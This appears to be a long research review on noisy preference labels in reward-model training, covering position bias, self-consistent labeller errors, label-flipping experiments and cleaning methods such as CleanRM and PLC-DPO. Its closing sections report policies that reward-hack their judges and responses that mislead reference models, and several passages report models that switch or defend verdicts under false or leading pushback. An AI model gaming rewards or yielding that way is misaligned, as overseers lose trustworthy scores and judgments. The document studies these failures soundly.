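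Five of the six models kept their verdict after the two texts were swapped 57% to 78% of the time on the quarter of pairs with the closest human ratings, and 84% to 97% of the time on the quarter with the widest gap. The sixth, Gemma-3-4B, kept its verdict on only 22% of all the reading-passage pairs, and whenever it was inconsistent it chose the text that came first. Its ranking of the passages still correlated with the human ranking almost as well as GPT-5.4 nano's did (0.68 against 0.69), although GPT-5.4 nano was consistent on 78% of pairs.

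Consistency on far pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how closely a model's ranking matched the human one. The correlation was 0.25 for close pairs and 0.56 for all pairs together, and neither was statistically significant. With only 12 points, one for each model on each set of texts, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

The Bradley-Terry model gives a reason to expect this. If the true gap in quality is d, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by

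ln sigmoid(d) − ln sigmoid(−d) = d

The weaker text should win 45% of the time at a gap of 0.2, so a verdict in its favour is unsurprising. At a gap of 3 it should win 5% of the time, so such a verdict is strong evidence of an error.

A flipped label on a close pair still affects reward-model training. The slope of the loss is sigmoid(d) − p, where d is the difference between the two responses' scores and p is the label, so switching a hard label from 1 to 0 changes the slope by exactly 1, whatever the value of d. Flips on close pairs do little damage because they go in both directions and tend to cancel. They would stop cancelling if the labeller decided every close pair by length. Its labels on those pairs would then be perfectly consistent, and the reward model would learn from them to favour length.

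Close pairs also matter more in reinforcement learning than in Brocai and Becker's rankings. The reward model has to choose among a policy's responses to one prompt, and these are often similar in quality, as in the hard version of SAGE. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as models improve and candidates become harder to separate.

When a verdict flips during an audit, the label deserves inspection if the two responses clearly differ in quality. If they are close in quality, a developer can use a soft label near 0.5 instead. A position bias found on one task may not hold on another. When GPT-5.4 mini was inconsistent, it chose the first text 97% of the time for reading passages but 3% for essays.

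### Mistakes that repeat every time

Consistency checks can't find an error that the labeller makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error. Its definition compares the model's greedy answer, made by choosing the most probable token at each step, with 15 more answers generated with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.5. The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and mean the same thing, and inconsistent if any of them differ in meaning.

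The study tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models from 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions rather than preference verdicts. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors. For example, if inconsistent errors fall from 30 questions in 100 to 10 while self-consistent errors stay at 8, the self-consistent share rises from 21% to 44%.

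Tan and colleagues then tested methods of detecting errors. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. A method that measures variation among the sampled answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Scores can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary a little, while self-consistent errors, by definition, never do. Detectors trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, which was still lower than their scores on inconsistent ones.

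For example, suppose a labeller is right 70% of the time and a developer takes the majority verdict of five reasoning traces.

- If errors are independent, the majority is right when at least three traces are right, which happens 84% of the time.
- If every error repeats in all five traces, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single trace.
- If the labeller is always wrong on 20% of pairs and right 87.5% of the time on the rest, a single trace is again right 70% of the time. The majority is right 79% of the time, and no number of extra traces can take it past 80%.

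Keeping only unanimous verdicts can make the labels less accurate. With independent errors, the five traces agree on 17% of pairs, and nearly 99% of those labels are right. In the mixed case they agree on 61% of pairs, but only 67% of those labels are right. This is worse than using one trace for every pair, because the filter discards some pairs that the labeller usually gets right while keeping all those it always gets wrong. The majority votes and confidence filters used to build data for GRAM-R² carry the same risk.

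### Asking a different model

Self-consistent errors tend to differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a second detector on another model's activations as it read the answer. Combining the two detectors raised the score for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

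The errors of two labellers probably overlap by much more than 9.6%. A trivia question has many possible wrong answers, but a comparison has only one, so two labellers that are both wrong must give the same verdict. If each is wrong on 30% of pairs, the second repeats 30% of the first one's errors even when their errors are unrelated, and more when they share a bias.

Ai and colleagues found such a bias in their advertising test. When nothing marked the advertisement as sponsored, people liked it best late in the answer, but seven of the eight models liked it best after the answer ended. A majority vote of all eight matched human choices significantly less often than Qwen3-8B did after training on a modest set of human comparisons. Before that training, Qwen3-8B had done worse than any of the eight.

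Panels of models have also done little to improve consistency on hard pairs. Feng and colleagues combined the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large Qwen model. On the hard version of SAGE, the panel's order inconsistency was 24.5%, compared with 25.0% for its best member. Two of the three models come from the same family, so a more varied panel might do better.

### Averaging several traces

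Self-consistency sampling, which averages or votes over several traces, gave opposite results in two studies of preference labels. In Constitutional AI, averaging over five traces was slightly more accurate than ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. Lee and colleagues averaged 16 traces for each order of the responses in their summarisation task, and agreement with people fell at every temperature they tried.

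| Traces | Temperature | Labeller agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8 |

The two studies probably made different comparisons, in which case their results don't conflict. The single trace in the table is the greedy one, so the other rows differ from it in temperature as well as in the number of traces. Lee and colleagues don't report agreement for a single trace at temperature 1. If it was 70%, averaging raised agreement and the higher temperature lowered it. The Constitutional AI study seems to have compared one sampled trace with five, which would isolate the benefit of averaging.

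Lee and colleagues suspect that sampling at higher temperatures produces worse reasoning. This is plausible because an error can enter at any token. If each token had a 1% chance of introducing one, 46% of 61-token traces would contain at least one error. In one of their examples, the trace sampled at temperature 1 lists a diagnosis as a strength of the second summary, although only the first summary included it. However, they found no common pattern in the traces they read.

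Random errors can't be the whole explanation. If a higher temperature only flipped some verdicts at random, averaging would cancel most of the flips, and 16 traces should do better than 4. Lee and colleagues found that their results differed by no more than 0.4 points. The labeller's typical verdict at temperature 1 must therefore differ from its greedy verdict on some pairs, usually for the worse, and averaging more traces only estimates that typical verdict more precisely.

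Differences in the labellers and the tests may also have contributed. Anthropic's labeller had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while PaLM 2 had only been trained to follow instructions. The extra training may have made the Anthropic model's sampled traces more reliable. Anthropic's test also had only 438 comparisons. With accuracy around 85%, the standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points, so a small gain could be due to chance.

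Lee and colleagues round every label to a winner before measuring agreement, so their agreement figures can't show whether averaged labels distinguish close comparisons from clear ones, which a single trace does badly. A developer could take the verdict from the greedy trace and use a few sampled traces only to set the label's confidence. Neither study reports trying this, and an error repeated across the traces would still get a confident label.

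## Experiments that corrupt or clean the labels

A consistency audit can find some wrong labels but can't measure how much harm they do. To measure that, researchers flip a known share of the labels in a preference dataset, train a model on the result, and test it on unaltered labels. Other experiments apply a remedy to the damaged data and measure how much of the lost performance it recovers.

### Two results from 2024

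In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already scores 50%. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it means scoring 63%, which preserves 13 of the 20 points above chance. Keeping 79% means scoring about 55%, which preserves about 5 of those points.

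Accuracy holds up under label noise because it depends only on which response gets the higher score. Shen and colleagues found that extra noise moved the predicted probabilities towards 0.5 but left most of them on the same side of 0.5. On UltraFeedback, the average mismatch between predicted probability and actual accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the flipped labels offset some of the reward model's overconfidence.

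Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, reported that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points can lower a policy's win rate by 30 percentage points. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model, treated as the source of truth, to label pairs of responses from a small policy. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the policy on them with DPO, and used the same reward model to measure how often the trained policy beat its starting version.

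The win rate fell steeply only when the labels were already close to useless. Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45% noise the trained policy still won more than half of its comparisons, and at 50% it won slightly fewer than half.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Random flips at rate ε leave a fraction 1 − 2ε of the original signal, so raising the rate from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all of it. The studies also use different measures. Policy training depends on the size of the score gaps as well as their direction, so noise can weaken it while barely changing a reward model's accuracy.

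### What accuracy misses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the score gaps directly. Wu used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. One reward model was built on DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and the other on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B. At each flip rate, Wu trained the DeBERTa model five times and the Gemma model three times.

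The table gives the DeBERTa results. The third column is the share of test pairs that the model ranked differently from a model trained on the original labels.

| Labels flipped | Drop in accuracy (points) | Rankings changed | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% | 0.15 |

With 10% of the labels corrupted, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, which a developer could easily overlook, but about one ranking in nine changed. Roughly 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably also occur between two training runs on clean labels.

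The reward margin, the average score gap between the preferred response and the other one, was already shrinking. According to curves that Wu fitted to the results, it halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. The DeBERTa figure is consistent with the theory of random flips, which predicts that narrow gaps halve at a flip rate of 25% and wide gaps at lower rates. Gemma's margin halved at a higher rate than the theory allows, but the theory describes fully fitted models, and both models made only one pass through the data.

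The labels already contained errors before these flips. Wu puts the existing noise in HH-RLHF at 10% to 15%, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. That estimate looks low, because if researchers and crowdworkers were equally accurate and made independent errors, 63% agreement would mean that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Flipping 16% of the labels at random would then raise the error rate to about 33%.

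At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information, but the model's scores still weren't random. Longer responses tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score. Wu compares this with 0.16 for the clean model, but that figure is a linear correlation, and the linear correlation for the model trained on noise was 0.15. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the preference for length grew. A model can't learn this preference from random labels, so it presumably comes from the pretrained model.

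To test whether smaller margins matter in use, Wu had another model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model selected the response it scored highest, and a clean reward model scored that selection. Picking the best of 64 with a clean reward model raised this score by 0.335. With half the labels flipped, the gain was zero. The corrupted models' own scores for their selections kept rising as they chose from more responses. This is weak evidence that the selected responses were better, since the highest of 64 scores is almost always higher than the highest of 8, but a developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

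Statistical tests could detect even 10% label corruption by comparing several training runs. At 20% or more, a single corrupted model was enough. Both methods need a reward model known to be clean, which a developer with noisy labels doesn't have.

### Which pairs have the wrong labels

Wu also chose labels to flip by difficulty, in one version flipping the 30% of pairs with the widest margins and in another the 30% with the narrowest. Flipping the wide-margin pairs left most of the signal intact in both reward models, but flipping the narrow-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa disagreed with the clean model on 23% of test pairs after the wide-margin flips and on 40% after the narrow-margin flips, almost as often as when half of all labels were flipped at random.

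This result may not contradict the theory that errors on close calls are fairly harmless, because that theory assumes errors in both directions. Wu's version mislabeled every close pair, which amounts to a consistent rule. Two of the three kinds of noise used by Gao and colleagues put most of the errors on close pairs but never made the wrong verdict more likely than the right one. Those two kinds did about as much damage as the same number of random flips, which supports this reading.

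The mild effect of flipping clear pairs is harder to explain. Wu argues that close pairs drive most of the learning. Once a reward model scores a clear pair correctly, a correct label on it does have little effect, but a wrong label has a large one. If the scores differ by 3, the slope of the loss is about 0.05 in size with the right label and 0.95 with the wrong one, compared with 0.5 for two equal scores. On that basis, flipping the clear pairs should have hurt more. The finding needs replication before developers use it to decide which labels to check.

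A label can also be wrong about how much better a response is. HelpSteer2, a set of human comparisons, records preferences on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3, with 0 for a tie. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model that learns which range of score gaps corresponds to each level. They then corrupted the labels, either by moving them one level up or down or by replacing them with a random level. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench. The last column is calculated from the three-in-seven chance that a random level favours the wrong response.

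| Labels changed | Moved one level | Replaced at random | Winners reversed by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 | 43% |

Moving every label by one level did no visible harm. Afsharrad and colleagues call this systematic noise, but each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors favoured neither response. A one-level move also can't reverse a preference, since at most it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. The experiment shows that a reward model can tolerate imprecise information about how strong a preference is, as long as the winner is right. The uneven results in the second column also suggest that scores vary by a few points by chance, which may explain part of the 3.9-point drop at 25% random replacement.

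This is mildly reassuring for labels written after a reasoning trace, which carry little information about how close the two responses were in quality. The more serious fault in these labels is a confident preference for the wrong response.

### Defending a choice nobody made

Wu's study takes its main idea from psychology. In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

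Wu repeated this with 50 crowdworkers, who each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed them their selected response on a new page and asked them to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected response instead. The participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

In one case, a user had asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, and a participant chose a response that explained the link with Venus. The page then showed the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

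The 91% figure overstates how much people forgot. In 69 of the 200 justifications, participants described the response they had originally chosen, even though the screen showed a different one. In 42 they described the swapped response, and in 71 they wrote something too vague to match to either response, such as "Good response. I like it".

The result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the software had already recorded each choice and nobody asked the participants to choose again. It is more worrying for written explanations, which developers use to train and grade generative reward models. If people can sincerely justify the response they rejected, their reasons are weak evidence of why they chose the other one. Keeping both responses on the screen, as many annotation tools do, would probably reduce the problem. The participants' choices matched the dataset's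 labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a more direct sign that the labels are noisy.

In a similar test, fifteen language models each compared 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other response and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

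The written reasoning helped some models keep to their verdicts. When the first answer gave only the letter of the chosen response, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, six still rejected it almost every time, and one became less likely to accept it. A reasoning trace can therefore work as a record of the verdict, whether or not it was right.

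Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice, called the other response much better and suggested that the model reconsider, a typical model switched its choice 91% of the time. This is a risk for pipelines that ask a labeller to review its verdicts, particularly if the request hints at the expected answer, but not for ordinary labelling, where the labeller gives one verdict and nobody disputes it.

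Wu adds that models accepted the false claim more often when their first preference was "weak", meaning that the verdict disagreed with the human label. In those cases the false claim favored the response that people had preferred, so a model that accepted it may have been correcting a mistake.

### Noise estimates for public datasets

Establishing how much label noise a real dataset contains is harder than measuring the harm from a known amount. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source program that compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that hasn't trained on that example. Cleanlab flags a label if the classifier confidently predicts a different one.

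| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged as probably wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The estimates don't show that model-made labels are cleaner than human ones. The 321,600 examples from HH-RLHF are exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that the team split each pair into two examples and labeled the winning response good and the losing one bad. A good response that lost to an excellent one would then be labeled bad, and a classifier that sees it alone would disagree with that label even though the comparison was right. The three datasets with low estimates contain ratings of individual responses, which suit this method much better.

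Comparisons with reference labels give far higher error rates for model-made labels. AI labellers disagreed with the reference on between 15% and 41% of pairs, depending on the task, in published results that Gao and colleagues collected. Some of these disagreements are legitimate, but Cleanlab would also miss any error that a labeller makes consistently, because the classifier learns to predict the error. If GPT-4 overrated long answers throughout UltraFeedback, a classifier trained on its ratings would overrate them too and would not flag those errors.

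Software bugs also cause wrong labels. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release. After people found the bug by reading examples and corrected the ratings, the preferred response changed in nearly half of cases.

### Removing suspicious labels

Discarding doubtful pairs is the simplest remedy. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which their reward model was confident that one response was better. This did not help with randomly flipped labels, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. When errors fell mainly on close pairs, a confidence threshold of 0.8 improved the trained policy at every noise rate, even though it removed more than half the data. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the policy worse. These results are a best case because the same reward model measured confidence and defined the correct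 labels. A developer's own estimate of which pairs are close would be less reliable.

Co-teaching trains two models together. In each batch, each model selects the examples on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. The method relies on neural networks' tendency to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. Because the two models start from different random weights, they should make somewhat different mistakes, so each can screen out errors that the other would have learned.

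Pan and colleagues tested co-teaching against their own method, SelectiveRM, after flipping 20% of the labels in three datasets. SelectiveRM compares each label with the model's predictions for similar responses. It matches labels to predictions at a cost of

cost = distance between the two responses + loss(label, prediction)

and looks for the cheapest set of matches overall, a calculation called optimal transport. The method can leave a set share of the data unmatched, ideally equal to the noise rate, and the model trains only on the matches. Suppose most correct answers to questions about trains are marked good, and one is marked bad because of a flip. Every nearby prediction contradicts its label, so matching it is expensive and the method drops it.

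The team measured the results with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. On HelpSteer, ordinary training scored 0.087, co-teaching 0.119 and SelectiveRM 0.308. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the scores were 0.642, 0.671 and 0.772. The gains were smaller on UltraFeedback, where the scores were 0.395, 0.416 and 0.461. In all these tests, the team trained a small network on top of a frozen language model to sort single responses into good and bad. Results for a full reward model trained on pairs could differ.

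SelectiveRM depends on wrong labels differing from the labels of similar examples, and the team acknowledges that the method may fail when errors follow a pattern. If a labeller marks every friendly but wrong answer about trains as good, those labels agree with one another. The method would keep them all and might drop the few that the labeller got right.

### A few clean labels

Trusted labels can reveal errors of this kind. A second study, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), set aside 5% of the training data with correct labels and randomly flipped some of the other labels. The probability of a flip depended on how a separate reward model had scored the response.

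CleanRM first estimates two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response is marked bad, and ν, the chance that a bad one is marked good. It converts each label, recorded as 1 for good or 0 for bad, into an estimate of the truth:

estimate = (label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

It then adjusts the two rates until these estimates match the clean labels of similar responses, again using optimal transport. Finally, it trains the reward model with a loss corrected for those rates. This correction is much like the one for random flips, but it uses separate rates for each response.

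If a labeller marks 60% of good short answers as bad but never marks a bad one as good, then μ is 0.6 and ν is 0 for short answers. A label of 1 becomes 2.5, and a label of 0 stays at 0. Since 40% of good short answers have a label of 1, their average estimate is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which is correct. The method can handle a labeller that is usually wrong about a class of good answers if μ and ν add up to less than 1 and the clean set includes enough short answers.

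The table shows R² on unmodified test data. TrainRef is the strongest of the earlier methods that also use clean labels.

| Method | Clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | No | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

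On HelpSteer, ordinary training did worse than always guessing the average. A version of CleanRM with one error rate for the whole dataset scored only 0.100, so most of CleanRM's gain there came from estimating a separate rate for each response. This supports the theoretical argument against correcting uneven noise with a single rate. SelectiveRM did nearly as well as TrainRef without using any clean labels, so having clean labels wasn't enough by itself.

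CleanRM's lead depends partly on the measure, since other methods did better on all three datasets by average absolute error. The main comparison also lacks a reward model trained on the clean 5% alone, so it doesn't show how much the noisy 95% contributed. On UltraFeedback, performance levelled off with about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the data.

The better reward models also produced safer policies. Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 for safety on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, when trained with the ordinary reward model, 0.727 with SelectiveRM and 0.794 with CleanRM.

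### Correcting labels during training

Other methods try to repair labels without any trusted data. One is label smoothing, which softens all labels equally. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained three policies on UltraFeedback and compared label smoothing with ordinary DPO for each policy on seven sets of prompts. Label smoothing did worse in 18 of the 21 comparisons.

Their own method, posterior label correction, decides separately for each pair whether to trust the label, reverse it or treat the pair as a tie. As evidence, it uses the policy's current reward gap between the two responses, m, which is positive when the policy agrees with the label. The method subtracts the recent average gap and divides by the recent standard deviation to get z. It then gives each option a weight proportional to

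- trust: a × e^(z/s)
- reverse: b × e^(−z/s)
- tie: c × e^(−|z|/t)

where a, b and c are starting weights, and s and t control how quickly the weights respond to the evidence. The loss is a weighted mixture of the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and ln(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the two rewards together. Training begins with ordinary DPO and brings in the correction gradually, with more influence on pairs where one option clearly dominates.

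If the starting weights are equal and s and t are both 1, a pair with z = −2 gets a weight of about 96% on reversal. This can happen even when the policy ranks the labelled winner higher. For example, if the average gap is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a gap of 1 has z = −2. The starting weights and the gradual introduction limit such mistakes, but the method can reverse correct labels even in a dataset with no errors.

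PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, against 55.5% for the next-best method. However, the smallest policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, won only 42.5% on MT-Bench. The results also depend on the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the 7-billion-parameter policy won 61.4% in the main evaluation, compared with 58.9% for the rival method ROPO, but the figures were 56.8% and 56.5% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged.

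These main results have an advantage over most of the other trials because Cho and colleagues added no noise to UltraFeedback's model-generated labels, so PLC-DPO had to deal with whatever errors the labelling model had made. The gain doesn't prove that PLC-DPO found those errors, since pulling rewards together on uncertain pairs could help even if every label were right. If the policy had already learned to favour longer answers, a correct label in favour of a shorter one would also count as evidence that the label was flipped.

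### Curating 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cleaned preference data on a much larger scale, starting with 40 million preference pairs. People first verified the labels for a small part of the data, and language models then used those verified examples as guidance to judge the rest automatically. About 26 million pairs remained. Reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on these pairs, achieved the best results of their time on seven benchmarks.

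The developers' ablations suggest that performance depends on the quality of the curation as well as the amount of data. This is good evidence that human checks can improve labels even in datasets too large for people to read every pair. But nobody knows how many of the original 40 million labels were wrong, or how many of the remaining ones still are, so the ablations don't measure label noise. Language models did most of the checking, and they could have missed errors that they share with the original labellers.

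### When the errors follow a pattern

Most of these experiments flip labels at random, but a labeller's errors are largely systematic. Self-consistent errors, which a model repeats in every sample, are an extreme case. A reward model that tolerates 30% random flips may therefore not tolerate a labeller that is wrong 30% of the time.

A few experiments come closer. CleanRM's label flips varied with the response, and Wu flipped the labels of close pairs consistently, but neither imitated a known bias such as a preference for length. Xu and colleagues simulated flips that depended on features of the pair, and Xia and colleagues altered a labeller to favour long summaries.

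These studies lack a direct comparison of patterned and random label errors at equal noise rates. A researcher could take a clean dataset, flip 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels, choosing only pairs where the better response is shorter, and flip the same number at random in a second copy. Training a reward model on each copy would show how much more damage the patterned errors do. The test set would need many pairs in which the shorter response is better, so that a learned preference for length would show up as errors.

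## What happens when policies are trained on these rewards

Training a policy tests a reward model more severely than a fixed test set does. The policy keeps writing new responses and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well, so in effect it searches for responses that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward model badly overrates one kind of response, which makes up one in 1,000 of the responses in both the test set and the policy's initial output. About 0.2% of test pairs contain such a response, so the error lowers test accuracy by at most 0.2 points. But with the usual penalty for drifting from the initial policy, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that kind of response by exp(gap / β), where the gap is how much more reward it gets than other responses and β is the penalty strength. With a gap of 10 and a β of 1, the odds rise about 22,000-fold, from 1:999 to about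 22:1, so about 96% of the policy's responses are overrated ones. The policy has to write one before training can reinforce it, but a run that samples eight responses to each of 100,000 prompts should produce about 800 even at the initial rate.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this kind of damage by optimising policies against a proxy reward model, then scoring the results with a stronger "gold" reward model that stood in for the true reward. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was about the same for larger and smaller policies. Penalising a policy for drifting from its starting point raised the proxy score it could reach at a given distance from that point, but did not measurably improve the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 billion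 to 4 billion parameters to model how the result depends on the amounts of preference data and optimisation. Past a certain point, more optimisation can stop helping or do harm.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark's fixed test was a good guide to how well it picks the best of several responses from an unchanged policy. Good accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning.

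### The Meta and Yale study

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether written reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. As the reference, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these scores.

Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the score directly. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reference's traces as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

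reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference's score)² / 81

or −1 for an invalid score. A judge that gives 6 when the reference gives 9 earns 0.89. This second stage mainly taught the judges to produce well-formed output.

Each judge then provided the reward for training three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on prompts the judges had not trained on. During training, the reference scored each policy's responses to another 1,000 prompts.

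The table compares the main versions of the judges. Agreement with the reference is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last column describes how well the policies did according to the reference's scores.

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
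| 8B, reasoning learned without the reference's traces | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, short traces (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium traces (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below long traces |
| 4B, long traces | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, long traces (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | High scores |

The judges' results on the fixed test barely predicted these differences. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but only training with the smaller judge produced policies that the reference scored highly.

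Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the reference collapsed. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but no size prevented it, and neither did a drift penalty. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, scores from the reference rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. With the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7 billion parameters, policies reached a higher peak than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size but still got worse afterwards.

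Liu and colleagues also tested what the reasoning judges needed. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the reference's traces, led to reward hacking. Judges trained on very short traces did too, but they also had less training data (125,000 examples), which could explain part of their weakness. Rubrics did not make up for the lack of traces. The reference wrote one for each prompt, and a non-reasoning judge used it both in training and when scoring the policies. This judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies still learned to exploit it.

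A smaller experiment, with judges that compared two responses instead of scoring one, gave the same result. The reasoning judge matched the reference's choice on 94.8% of test pairs and the non-reasoning judge on 90.0%, and only training with the reasoning judge produced a policy that the reference rated highly. Training a policy took about six times as long with these judges as with judges that gave scores, so the team tried only one policy.

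However, the high scores came largely from responses that misled the reference, and other judges too.

### Why a model reference can't prove quality

A simple model shows what the reference can and can't detect:

reference's score = quality + shared error

judge's score = quality + shared error + judge's own error

A policy can raise the judge's score by improving quality, by exploiting the judge's own error, or by exploiting the error the judge shares with the reference. Exploiting the judge's own error makes its score diverge from the reference score, which reveals the problem. When the policy exploits the shared error, both scores rise, so comparing them can't distinguish this from a real improvement in quality.

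This may explain the Meta and Yale results. A judge that learns only the reference's scores can make many errors of its own on unfamiliar responses, and the policy learns to exploit them. A judge that has learned to reason like the reference makes fewer such errors, but it probably inherits more of the reference's weaknesses. The study is therefore good evidence that reasoning traces help a judge imitate the reference on new kinds of response, but poor evidence that the resulting policies were better.

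*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a study of creative writing, seems at first to contradict this finding. The study also trained Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning, using verdicts from a 32-billion-parameter reference. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size. But when the judges compared pairs of new stories from a policy in training, training with the judges without reasoning produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

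The reference in the Meta and Yale study reasoned before it scored, while the reference in the creative-writing study gave its verdict at once. In each study, the judges that worked the same way as the reference usually did better. The reasoning judges in the creative-writing study had also learned from verdicts alone, like the reasoning judges that failed in the Meta and Yale study. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their reference and their non-reasoning judges may share preferences unrelated to good writing, though they did not test this. The studies also differ in subject, training method and length of training, so the type of reference may not fully explain the results.

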